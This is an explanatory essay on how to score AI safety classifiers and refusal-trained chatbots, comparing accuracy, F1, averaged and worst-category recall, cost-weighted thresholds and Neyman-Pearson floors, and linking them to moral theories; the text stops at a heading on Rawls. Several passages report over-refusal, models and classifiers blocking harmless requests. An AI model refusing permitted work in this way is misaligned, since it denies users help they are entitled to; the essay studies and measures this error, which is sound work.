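# Should a Safety System Optimize Average Accuracy or Worst-Category Recall?

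## What a safety system decides, and how its errors are counted

A safety system is software that keeps a chatbot, a social network or another online service from producing or carrying content that its operator forbids. A typical policy forbids, among other things, insults, threats, encouragement of self-harm, instructions for weapons, and sexual material involving children. These systems miss some forbidden content and also block some harmless content.

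A safety system may catch nearly nine in ten harmful requests of one kind and only six in ten of another. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a system therefore has to choose whether to aim for the best overall result, the best result on the kind of harm it catches worst, or some combination. These goals conflict because catching more of one kind of harm usually means blocking more harmless requests, and operators will tolerate only so much of that.

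### From a score to a flag

Many safety systems contain a safety classifier, or guard model, which labels a request, reply or post as violating a policy or not, and often identifies the kind of violation. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made in partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, describes two places for a guard model in a chatbot. An input guard checks the user's prompt before the main model answers. An output guard checks the answer before the user sees it, which helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful reply.

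The classifier works from a taxonomy, a list of harm categories. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide lists 13 for its moderation model, which outside developers can use for free. Six are broad (harassment, hate, illicit, self-harm, sexual and violence), and seven are narrower categories within them (harassment/threatening, hate/threatening, illicit/violent, self-harm/intent, self-harm/instructions, sexual/minors and violence/graphic). Categories overlap by design, so a violent threat against an ethnic group counts as both hate and hate/threatening. Overlap is common in other taxonomies too. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) sorted unsafe conversations into 15 categories and found that 35% of them belonged in more than one.

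For each item, OpenAI's model returns 13 scores between 0 and 1, one per category, and a higher score means more confidence that the item belongs in that category. A threshold then turns the score into a flag. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built at the company Reflection for reviewing logged conversations. It gives 14 scores and by default flags an item when any of them reaches 0.5. Operators can move that threshold or set a different one for each category. Raising a threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

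This control depends on the quality of the scores. When Ovalle and colleagues used large reasoning models as classifiers, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, which left little room for adjustment. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 87.3% of harmful requests when it could flag up to 10% of safe ones, but only 46.6% when the limit was 5%. Iris Content Guard, which was trained to produce graded scores, dropped from 88.6% to 78.6% over the same change.

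The operator decides separately what to do after the system flags something. It can refuse the request, remove the post, send the item to a human reviewer or act against the account. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's announcement of a milder option, a system that responds to a flagged cybersecurity, biology or chemistry request by handing the conversation to a less capable model and informing the user.

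### Models that refuse by themselves

Developers can also train a chatbot to refuse prompts itself, without a classifier. *RISA* (2026), a paper on correcting refusals, describes this safety training as adjusting the model's parameters until its behavior on each prompt P matches a target label s(P), which is 1 if the model should refuse and 0 if it should answer.

The practical difference lies in who can adjust what. An operator can change a classifier's threshold, or swap the whole classifier, without touching the chatbot. A model that refuses by itself has no such dial: the boundary between refusing and answering is spread through its parameters, and developers usually move it by training further. (*RISA* itself proposes a way around this, which changes refusals at run time and leaves the parameters alone.)

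Both designs can make the same two errors. They can let a harmful request through, or they can over-refuse, which means declining or blocking a harmless one. In *RISA*'s notation, over-refusal is a refusal where s(P) = 0. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), safety training produces over-refusal by tying refusal to certain cues, so the model is more likely to reject a harmless query the closer its meaning is to those cues. With classifiers, developers choose the tradeoff between the two errors more openly. Anthropic set the classifiers around its Fable 5.1 model with a wide safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, and said the classifiers would therefore continue to block some benign uses.

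A model that refuses every prompt never answers a harmful one, so a model's error rate on harmful prompts means little without its error rate on harmless ones. To measure both, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested refusal-trained models on matched sets of 1,539 prompts that should be refused and 1,539 that should be answered, and reported the refusal rate on each set.

A given model faces this tradeoff at a given time, but a better model can improve on both sides, as OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra did relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can also give responses between full help and a flat refusal. OpenAI moved its GPT-5 models from hard refusals toward "safe-completions", a training approach based on the safety of what the model writes. Models that do their own refusing still perform unevenly across categories. Anthropic found very low over-refusal in Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but some worsening in conversations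 about suicide and self-harm.

### Counting the errors

Ovalle and colleagues tested Iris Content Guard on 3,195 requests, 1,479 of them harmful and 1,716 safe. They set the threshold so that the classifier flagged at most 5% of the safe requests, and it caught 1,162 of the harmful ones. That limit allows up to 85 false flags, and the table below assumes that all 85 occurred.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
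|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,162 true positives (TP) | 317 false negatives (FN) | 1,479 |
| Harmless | 85 false positives (FP) | 1,631 true negatives (TN) | 1,716 |

All the basic metrics come from these four counts.

| Metric | What it measures | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all items labeled correctly | (TP + TN) / all items | 87.4% |
| Recall | Share of truly harmful items that the system catches | TP / (TP + FN) | 78.6% |
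| Precision | Share of flagged items that are truly harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 93.2% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items that the system wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 5.0% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 85.3% |

Precision depends heavily on how much of the traffic is harmful. Nearly half of the test requests were harmful, a much larger share than in normal use. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, 10,000 requests would yield about 79 correct flags and 490 wrong ones. Precision would drop from 93% to about 14%.

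Accuracy has a worse problem when harms are rare, because a model can score well while missing most of them. Google's machine-learning course gives the standard example: if 1% of items are positive, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate and useless. Real guard models can come close to this. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, includes a sample of model responses on child sexual exploitation in which 33 were unsafe. Labeling every response safe would have given 72.5% accuracy. Choosing between the guard models PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard by accuracy would have favored PolyGuard, 73.3% to 70.8%, even though it caught only three of the 33 unsafe responses and Qwen3Guard caught 29.

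F1 avoids this problem because its formula leaves out true negatives, and Artificial Analysis uses an average F1 as its headline number. But F1 still combines false positives and false negatives into one figure, so the same comparison also reports recall and the share of safe content allowed through.

### One number for many categories

A system with 14 categories has 14 recalls, and there are several ways to reduce them to one. The page for scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a function in a widely used Python library, defines the three standard averages:

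- Pooled, or "micro": add up the counts from all categories, then compute the metric once.
- Unweighted, or "macro": compute the metric in each category, then take the plain mean.
- Weighted by size: compute the metric in each category, then take a mean in which each category counts in proportion to its number of true items.

The worst-category score is simpler still. It is the lowest value found in any category, with no averaging.

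In the Iris test, recall on requests ranged from 61.1% for chemical weapons (96 of 157) to 88.3% for coercive control (106 of 120), which includes grooming. Worst-category recall was therefore 61.1%. Pooled recall was 78.6%, and the unweighted mean across categories was 78.9%. Weighting the mean by category size also gives 78.6%. The weighted mean always equals pooled recall when each harmful item has one category, because multiplying each category's recall by its size gives the number of items caught.

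The pooled and unweighted figures nearly agree here only because the test set has similar numbers of items in each category, between 87 and 157. Real traffic is uneven, so pooled recall there mostly reflects the categories with the highest prevalence (share of all items). The unweighted mean, or macro recall, gives every category equal weight. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) interprets macro recall as the probability that the system correctly classifies an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen category. But macro recall can still be near 79% when recall in one category is 61%.

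Opitz points out that "macro F1" can refer to two different formulas. One takes the mean of the categories' F1 scores, and the other takes the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. The results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a published "macro F1" is hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used. He also found that researchers often choose a metric without a convincing argument for it.

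Recall also depends on what counts as a catch. In the Iris figures above, a harmful request counts as caught if any category score passes the threshold. If only the score for the correct category counts, pooled recall falls from 78.6% to 75.3%, and recall on illegal activities falls from 76.4% to 66.4%. The looser count is relevant when every flag leads to the same block, and the stricter count matters when the category determines who reviews the item or what happens to the account.

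Worst-category recall also depends on how the taxonomy divides content into categories. Reflection's list has separate categories for chemical weapons, biological weapons, and radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas OpenAI's 13 categories include none of these by name. If Reflection merged its three weapons categories, their combined recall would be 71.9%, still the lowest of any category. The worst-category score would rise by almost 11 points, even though the system caught nothing more and pooled recall stayed the same.

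Poor performance on a category can also be a sign that the category is badly defined. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) compared five models of very different sizes and found that the same three categories lowered the macro F1 of all five. It attributes this more to the categories' definitions than to the models' capacity. If that is right, further training would be the wrong remedy.

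### Kinds of harm and groups of people

Harm categories divide violations by type, whereas much of the research on worst-case performance divides people into "groups" that share an attribute such as ethnicity, sex or age. Recall can be computed for either, since it can be computed for any subset of items, but the two divisions overlap. The hate category, for example, includes posts aimed at many demographic groups, so a classifier could catch most hateful posts and still miss most of those aimed at one minority. It could also wrongly flag harmless posts because they mention that minority, an error that recall does not measure.

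OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) keeps the two apart. It reports detection quality for each of the 13 categories, and then, under a separate heading, discusses bias toward certain demographic attributes. To reduce that bias, OpenAI generated sentences calling some subject selfish or foolish. With an ethnic group as the subject the sentence was an example of hate, and with a household object it was an example of safe text. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier version raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. (The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds.)

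The distinction between demographic groups and harm categories also matters for the moral arguments. Members of a demographic group can object that a system protects them less than it protects others. Harm categories are kinds of acts, so an argument for equal treatment of groups applies to them only with an extra premise about who suffers when the system misses each kind of harm. That premise is easy to supply for child exploitation and much harder for chemical weapons, whose victims could be anyone.

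### Three candidate answers

Suppose an operator has a false-positive budget, the largest false-positive rate that it allows. All categories draw on this one budget, as they did under the 5% limit in the Iris test. Write R for the recall in a category. The operator could then follow any of three rules:

- **Average:** choose the thresholds, or train the model, so that the average of R over all categories is as high as the budget permits. The average may be pooled or unweighted. This is what people loosely mean by optimizing average accuracy.
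- **Worst category:** make the lowest R as high as the budget permits, whatever happens to the average.
- **Floors plus average:** set a floor for each category, a minimum recall that it must reach whatever the overall score, and then make the average as high as possible among the settings that meet every floor.

The other two rules are extreme cases of setting a recall floor for each category. If every floor is zero, only the average matters. Using the same floor for every category, set as high as any setting can meet, gives the worst-category rule. Most choices of practical interest fall between these extremes. For example, the floor for chemical weapons might be far higher than the floor for insults.

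If every category had to reach 70% recall, Iris Content Guard would have passed on 13 of its 14 kinds of harmful request and failed on chemical weapons. The operator could lower the threshold for that category alone, but the extra false flags would count against the shared 5% budget. The system would then catch less of something else, unless the operator enlarged the budget or found a better classifier.

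## What each metric rewards: the mathematics

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the relative harm of missing a weapons request, missing an insult, and blocking a harmless question. Anyone who ranks systems by a single score makes these comparisons, often without noticing, because the formula fixes how many errors of one kind offset one error of another.

Suppose a platform tests two classifiers on 1,000 harmful items and 10,000 harmless ones. Each harmful item belongs to one category, and each classifier flags 200 of the harmless items, a false-positive rate of 2%.

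| | Items | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 900 | 810 (recall 0.90) | 765 (recall 0.85) |
| Self-harm | 90 | 72 (recall 0.80) | 72 (recall 0.80) |
| Weapons | 10 | 3 (recall 0.30) | 8 (recall 0.80) |
| All harmful items | 1,000 | 885 | 845 |

Classifier A catches 45 more harassment items than B, and B catches five more weapons items than A. They are otherwise equal, so B is better only if catching one weapons item matters more than catching nine harassment items.

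### The probability at which flagging pays

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, c_FP the cost of flagging a harmless item, and c_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through. Flagging does damage only if the item is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Letting the item through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

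p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. An operator needs to know only the ratio of the two costs, because doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged. Following the rule often means flagging something that is probably harmless. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because it would lose far more from a fraud than from annoying an honest customer. If false flags cost nothing, the threshold is zero and the system should flag everything.

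The right threshold differs between categories because c_FN does. The table uses illustrative severity weights of 1, 10 and 100 for misses, and two possible weights for a false flag. All are relative to one missed harassment item.

| Category | Severity weight | Threshold if a false flag costs 1 | Threshold if a false flag costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Self-harm | 10 | 0.091 | 0.048 |
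| Weapons | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0050 |

The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false flag. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives a medical example, in which treating every patient whose risk is 5% or more means regarding an untreated disease as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If Iris Content Guard's scores are true probabilities, a default threshold of 0.5 in all 14 categories would treat a missed chemical-weapons request as no worse than one wrongly flagged conversation. Ovalle and colleagues offer 0.5 only as a starting point and tell teams to choose thresholds on a labeled sample of their own conversations.

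Separate thresholds are still an approximation. Suppose an item has a 40% chance of being harassment, a 5% chance of being about self-harm, and a 55% chance of being harmless. Assign a loss of 1 to missed harassment, 10 to missed self-harm, and 1 to a false flag. Neither probability reaches its category's threshold, so the system lets the item through. But the expected loss from letting it through is 0.40 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.90, compared with 0.55 from flagging it. Where every flag leads to the same block, the operator should add up the weighted probabilities instead of checking each category separately.

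All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that a score of 0.2 corresponds to a 20% chance of harm. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers usually give scores too close to 0 or 1 but still rank items in roughly the right order. He suggests finding a threshold for them by experiment.

Calibration also depends on the prevalence of harm in the traffic. Elkan derived a correction for changes in prevalence, which is simplest in terms of odds, p / (1 − p). The corrected odds are the odds implied by the score, multiplied by the odds of harm in the new traffic and divided by the odds of harm in the old. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on data that are half harmful and gives an item a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where 1% of items are harmful, the odds become 9 × (0.01 / 0.99), or about 0.09, which is a probability of 1 in 12. An operator who kept the test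 set's threshold of 0.5 would flag items far less likely to be harmful than intended.

### Costs inside accuracy, recall averages and AUC

Accuracy counts every error the same. A scores higher because it gets 97.1% of the 11,000 items right, compared with 96.8% for B, and these scores would be the same if the weapons requests were insults. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that optimizing accuracy in criminal sentencing would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common metric at two of them.

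How far this can mislead is clear from an example of Assel and colleagues. One patient in five has a condition that is deadly if missed and easy to treat if found. One test detects 50% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients, and another has these two figures the other way round. Among 100 patients, the first test misses ten cases and raises four false alarms. The second misses one case and raises 40 false alarms. Accuracy favors the first test, with 14 errors to 41. With a miss counted as 19 false alarms, the totals are 194 and 59, and the second test is far better. (Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit, a score with the cost ratio built in.)

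An operator may not be able to name a single cost ratio. Flores and colleagues show that the Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, is an average of a classifier's costs over all possible ratios, including implausible ones. They propose averaging only over a plausible range. A platform could then compare classifiers even if it could agree only that a missed weapons request is between 20 and 500 times as bad as a false flag.

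Averages of recall also imply severity weights. Pooled recall counts every missed item equally, whatever its category. The unweighted mean, which favors B by 0.817 to 0.667, gives more weight to items in smaller categories. Missing one weapons item lowers weapons recall by 1/10, while missing one harassment item lowers harassment recall by 1/900, so the implied severity weights are 1 for harassment, 10 for self-harm and 90 for weapons. These weights come entirely from the composition of the test set, even if they look sensible. If the platform had collected 900 weapons items and ten harassment items, a missed harassment item would count 90 times as much as a missed weapons item.

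Another common score, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC needs no threshold, but it still depends on assumptions about costs. Flores and colleagues, following earlier work by the statistician David Hand, explain that it is an average over cost ratios in which the model's own scores determine how much each ratio counts. Adding easy negatives can also inflate AUC. In *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, Sumpter (2023) kept the positives and the difficult negatives in an artificial data set the same and raised the number of easy negatives from 100 to 10,000, which increased AUC from 0.68 to 0.96.

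### F1

In the example, A has an F1 of 1,770 / 2,085 = 0.849 and B has an F1 of 1,690 / 2,045 = 0.826. F1 leaves out true negatives, so adding 90,000 harmless items that neither classifier flags would not change either score.

F1 depends on prevalence, although it leaves out true negatives. Suppose the classifiers flag 2% of those extra 90,000 items, as they did with the first 10,000. False positives rise from 200 to 2,000, and A's F1 drops to 0.456 even though its recall and false-positive rate are unchanged. An F1 score from a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to performance on live traffic.

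The relative weight of false positives and false negatives in F1 follows from its formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The denominator equals the number of flagged items plus the number of harmful items. Flagging one more item, with probability p of being harmful, adds 1 to the denominator and on average 2p to the numerator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best policy is to flag an item when p is more than half the best achievable F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this for calibrated scores.

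An operator who maximizes F1 acts as if a miss were (2 − F*) / F* times as bad as a false flag, where F* is the best achievable F1. This ratio comes from setting F*/2 equal to c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

| Best achievable F1 | Threshold | Implied cost of a miss, in false flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 1.1 |
| 0.85 | 0.425 | 1.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 9 |

These ratios depend on how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless items and on how common harm is, not on anyone's judgment of how bad a miss is. With a better classifier, an operator maximizing F1 would treat misses as less serious. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 0.5, so F1 is never the right target for someone who thinks a false flag is worse than a miss.

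Lipton and colleagues draw out two odd consequences. The first is that the decision about one item depends on the other items in the batch. An item with a 10% chance of being positive is flagged if it is the most suspicious in its batch. If the same item is in a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the item is not flagged.

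The second is that a classifier with no information about a category maximizes F1 by flagging everything. This matters most for macro F1, the mean of the categories' F1 scores. Lipton and colleagues trained a system to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms and chose thresholds to maximize macro F1. It attached several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents. The system had learned almost nothing about these terms, and the false tags hardly lowered an average over thousands of terms. A safety team that tuned for macro F1 could likewise end up over-flagging a rare harm category that its classifier barely recognizes.

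F1 can also hide large differences in false positives between real guard models. On the Iris request test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matches Iris Content Guard on F1, 88.5% to 88.8%, but catches far fewer harmful requests under the 5% limit. *Exstill* (2026) reports a guard model that flags less than half as much harmless content as Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, although their F1 scores are within about one point of each other. In *BraveGuard* (2026), a general-purpose Llama model caught 98.3% of unsafe agent behavior on one benchmark by labeling most things unsafe. It beat the paper's own guard on F1, 70.6% to 68.2%, but its accuracy was only 55.2%, compared with 67.4% for the guard.

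The problem is worst on test sets that contain only harmful items, where a model that flags everything has a perfect F1. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank guards by mean F1 on six benchmarks, one of which contains only unsafe items. Their model's largest lead over the best competing system, 5.47 points, came on that benchmark, which they acknowledge cannot assess false alarms.

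Sumpter partly defends F1 by pointing out that maximizing it approximately maximizes the chance that both a randomly chosen positive item is flagged and a randomly chosen flagged item is truly positive. That is a reasonable goal, but only one in 100 harmful items in the example is a weapons item, so this defense gives no reason to prefer B.

### Worst-category recall

Worst-category recall favors B decisively, 0.80 to 0.30. So does a severity-weighted count of misses, under most plausible weights. With harassment misses weighted 1, self-harm misses 10 and weapons misses w, the totals are:

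- A: 90 × 1 + 18 × 10 + 7w = 270 + 7w
- B: 135 × 1 + 18 × 10 + 2w = 315 + 2w

B causes less weighted harm when w is greater than 9. The weight on self-harm makes no difference because both classifiers miss the same 18 self-harm items. An operator who counts a self-harm miss as ten harassment misses would prefer A only if they considered a weapons miss less serious than a self-harm miss.

This agreement does not carry over to other cases, because worst-category recall has serious faults. Most obviously, a system can score perfectly by flagging everything. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem, a "pessimistic" threshold set at the lowest score of any known harmful item. This threshold guarantees perfect recall on the observed data, but it also flags every harmless item that scores higher. One strange or mislabeled item can lower the threshold for everything.

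Worst-category recall also ignores severity, because it takes the lowest recall regardless of which category it comes from. A third classifier, C, also has 200 false positives and catches every weapons item, 80% of self-harm items and 75% of harassment items. Its worst-category recall is 0.75, from harassment, so it ranks below B. But C's weighted harm is 225 + 180 = 405, and B's is 315 + 2w, where w is the weight of a missed weapons item relative to a missed harassment item. C is therefore better when w is above 45. When w is 100, the totals are 970 for A, 515 for B and 405 for C.

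| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled recall | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.757 | A |
| F1 | 0.849 | 0.826 | 0.774 | A |
| Unweighted mean recall | 0.667 | 0.817 | 0.850 | C |
| Worst-category recall | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.75 | B |
| Weighted misses (1, 10, 100) | 970 | 515 | 405 | C |

Another fault of worst-category recall is that it depends on how a policy divides its categories. A category's recall is the average of its subcategories' recalls, weighted by size, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest part. Splitting a category can therefore only lower worst-category recall or leave it unchanged. Suppose B's ten weapons items consist of six chemical and four biological requests, and both misses are biological. Splitting weapons into these two categories lowers worst-category recall from 0.80 to 0.50, though the system's behavior has not changed. If every item is its own category,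 a single miss makes the score zero. Merging categories can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, as with the three weapons categories in the Iris test. An operator judged by this metric therefore has a reason to write a policy with fewer, broader categories, which is a strong argument for having someone else set the categories in advance.

The last fault is that rare categories have few test items, so their measured recalls are noisy. B caught eight of ten weapons items, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval) of 49% to 94% for its true recall. A caught three of ten, which gives an interval of 11% to 60%. The uncertainty is still large with 100 items per category. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports detection rates for guard models in 11 categories with 100 harmful items in each. The lowest rate was 85% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in its strict mode (interval 77–91%) and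 80% for Ministral 3B (interval 71–87%). These intervals overlap too much to establish which model has the better worst category.

Taking the minimum also biases the estimate downward. If a system's true recall were 90% in all 11 categories, the lowest of 11 estimates from 100 items each would average about 85%. A system with more categories would look even worse by chance alone.

### Budgets and floors

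The simplest fix is to apply the worst-category rule with a limit on false positives, here 2% of harmless items. Of the three classifiers, this rule selects B.

An operator who maximizes worst-category recall and can adjust each category's threshold freely uses false flags on the weakest category until its recall equals that of the next weakest. The operator then raises both together, and so on until the budget runs out, because the rule gives no reason to stop sooner. The categories that were behind end up with equal recall. If weapons requests closely resemble ordinary chemistry questions, raising weapons recall by the last few percent could use up most of the budget and leave little for the 990 other harmful items.

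A weighted average within a budget avoids that. The operator minimizes the severity-weighted count of misses subject to the same 2% limit. The solution gives every false flag the same weight, λ, and sets each category's threshold at λ / (λ + severity weight). The operator then lowers λ until the budget is used up. The two threshold columns in the earlier table use λ = 1 and λ = 0.5. A team with a firm budget and a list of severity weights therefore does not need to choose λ, because the budget determines it.

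Floors followed by a weighted average combine the two ideas. In symbols, with R for recall, f for a category's floor and β for the budget, the operator minimizes the weighted misses subject to R ≥ f in every category and a false-positive rate of at most β. Suppose A, B and C are the only settings available, and the operator counts all misses equally once the floors are met:

- With no floors, the choice is A.
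- With a floor of 0.70 for weapons, A is out, and B wins over C on pooled recall.
- With a floor of 0.95 for weapons, only C remains.
- With floors of 0.95 for weapons and 0.80 for harassment, nothing qualifies.

Conflicts like the last one are a general risk with floors. In *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, Tian and Feng (2021) study how to minimize a weighted sum of error rates while capping the error of chosen classes. They note that several caps may be impossible to satisfy together, and their method includes a test for this. If harmless content is one of the classes, the cap on its error is the false-positive budget, so their framework covers everything in the rule above, except that an item counts as correct only if it gets the right category, not just any flag.

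Tian and Feng also show that a floor acts as an extra weight on a class's errors, just large enough for the class to meet its cap. Adding these weights turns the capped problem into an ordinary cost-weighted one. A floor that the system already exceeds adds no weight. In the example, the weapons floor of 0.70 leads to the same choice as weighting a weapons miss 9 to 45 times as heavily as a harassment miss, and the floor of 0.95 leads to the same choice as any weight above 45.

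A floor implies a severity weight, even though the operator never has to write one down. Not having to state a weight is a common argument for floors, and Tian and Feng list it as an advantage of their approach, but the operator would do well to compute the implied weight. If a floor of 0.99 for some category meant blocking 10,000 harmless questions for each additional catch, the operator might reconsider, or might decide that the tradeoff is acceptable.

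Floors and weights respond differently when conditions change. Suppose users find new phrasings that make weapons requests harder to detect. Catching each weapons item now produces more false flags, so under fixed severity weights the best setting has lower weapons recall. Under a floor, weapons recall stays the same and the implied weight on weapons items rises, which means lower recall in other categories or more false flags for harmless users. Which is preferable depends partly on the moral question of whether people have a claim to some minimum of protection.

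### Neyman-Pearson classification

In the hypothesis tests that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced in 1928 and 1933, a researcher first limits the probability of a false alarm, usually to 5%, and then minimizes the probability of a miss. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the version with many possible alternatives, in which the researcher tries to keep the largest miss probability small. If each alternative is a harm category, this is the rule of maximizing the lowest recall within a false-positive budget.

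Neyman-Pearson classification applies the same idea to classifiers by bounding one type of error and minimizing the other. A safety team can cap false positives at 5% and catch as much as possible, as in the Iris test, or cap the miss rate for weapons requests and minimize false flags.

A classifier can exceed such a cap even when its threshold is set by the obvious method, which is to keep the error rate in a sample just within the limit. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 items each, with a limit of 5%. The true error rate was above the limit in about half of the cases, as expected, because a sample estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

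Their solution is to leave a margin. They set aside a sample of the class whose error they want to cap, sort its scores, and choose a cutoff from that list so strict that the true error exceeds the limit α with a probability of at most δ. This requires a minimum number of items. Suppose a team puts the threshold just below the lowest score among n held-out weapons items, the most cautious choice that the sample can support. If the true miss rate at some threshold were α, all n items would score above it with probability (1 − α)^n. The team needs that probability to be no more than δ, which gives

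n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With δ at 5%, the minimums are as follows.

| Recall floor | Held-out items needed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 299 |

The platform in the example has ten weapons items, too few to guarantee even a recall floor of 0.80 at this level of confidence. It could guarantee at most about 0.74, and only by setting the threshold below the scores of all ten. A team with more than the minimum number of items can usually set a higher threshold and so flag less harmless content. The calculation also assumes that future requests resemble the sample, which is doubtful when people are trying to get around the classifier.

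*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) cites an estimate that about 5% of labels in real data sets are wrong. It explains that a method that ignores this controls the error rate against the recorded labels, not the true ones. Earlier work it cites found that, in the two-class case, this made the cap too strict and the rate of the other error unnecessarily high. Safety labels are probably noisier than average. The panel of language models that labeled training data for Iris Content Guard agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Zhang and colleagues can correct for unknown label errors, but only by assuming that the errors depend on an item's true class and not on its content. That assumption looks weak for borderline requests, because people label them inconsistently.

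Even when a classifier keeps one error rate under its cap, the other can be high. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates this with data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, and proposes letting the classifier return no decision on some cases. The classifier can then keep both error rates low among the cases it does decide. A moderation team would send the undecided items to human reviewers, so staff time limits how many items the classifier can leave undecided.

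## Moral theories and the fairness measures that express them

Philosophers have long argued about how to divide benefits and burdens when helping some people means doing less for others. Their main answers correspond to the scoring rules for classifiers. The table shows this for A, B and C, the three classifiers that each wrongly flag 200 of 10,000 harmless items. Recall in harassment, self-harm and weapons is 0.90, 0.80 and 0.30 for A; 0.85, 0.80 and 0.80 for B; and 0.75, 0.80 and 1.00 for C.

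| Moral view | Central idea | Matching rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Make total or average welfare as high as possible | Lowest severity-weighted count of misses (weights 1, 10 and 100) | C |
| Maximin | Make the worst-off as well off as possible | Highest worst-category recall | B |
| Egalitarian | Inequality is bad in itself | Smallest gap between recalls | B |
| Priority | A benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is | Average that gives extra weight to low recalls | C, or B if the extra weight is very strong |
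| Sufficiency | Everyone should have enough | A floor of 0.70 in every category, then the highest pooled recall | B |

A has the highest pooled recall and F1, yet none of the five rules selects it. The theories differ on whether B or C is better, a difference that goes back to a 1970s argument about what a fair-minded person would choose without knowing their own place in society.

### An equal chance of being anyone

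A wealthy man who prefers capitalism because it made him wealthy is expressing a personal preference. To the economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, his preference becomes a moral judgment only if he chooses as though he had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place. With n people whose levels of welfare would be u₁ to uₙ, each place has a probability of 1/n, and the chooser's expected welfare is

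(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n.

This is the average, so a chooser who maximizes expected welfare picks the arrangement with the highest average.

In Harsanyi's argument, the chooser could end up in the place of anyone the safety system affects, including the target of a harassment campaign, a child in an abusive image, someone killed in an attack, and a chemistry student whose question the system blocked. The chooser weighs each place by how bad it would be and how many people are in it. The total is the severity-weighted count of misses plus the harm from false flags. The argument doesn't support maximizing an unweighted average of recall, because recall is not welfare. It also doesn't include a separate false-positive budget, because the total already counts people who are wrongly blocked.

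Harsanyi's argument requires numbers for how bad each outcome is, which he derives from people's choices under risk. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least 1,000 times as much as the $5. By the same logic, someone who would accept being insulted for certain to avoid a one-in-500 chance of a violent assault regards the assault as at least 500 times as bad. Comparing one person's losses with another's is harder, because one has to imagine having the other person's circumstances and tastes. Harsanyi admits that such comparisons can be badly wrong, but points out that people make them whenever they decide which friend needs their time more.

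### Rawls's case for the worst-off

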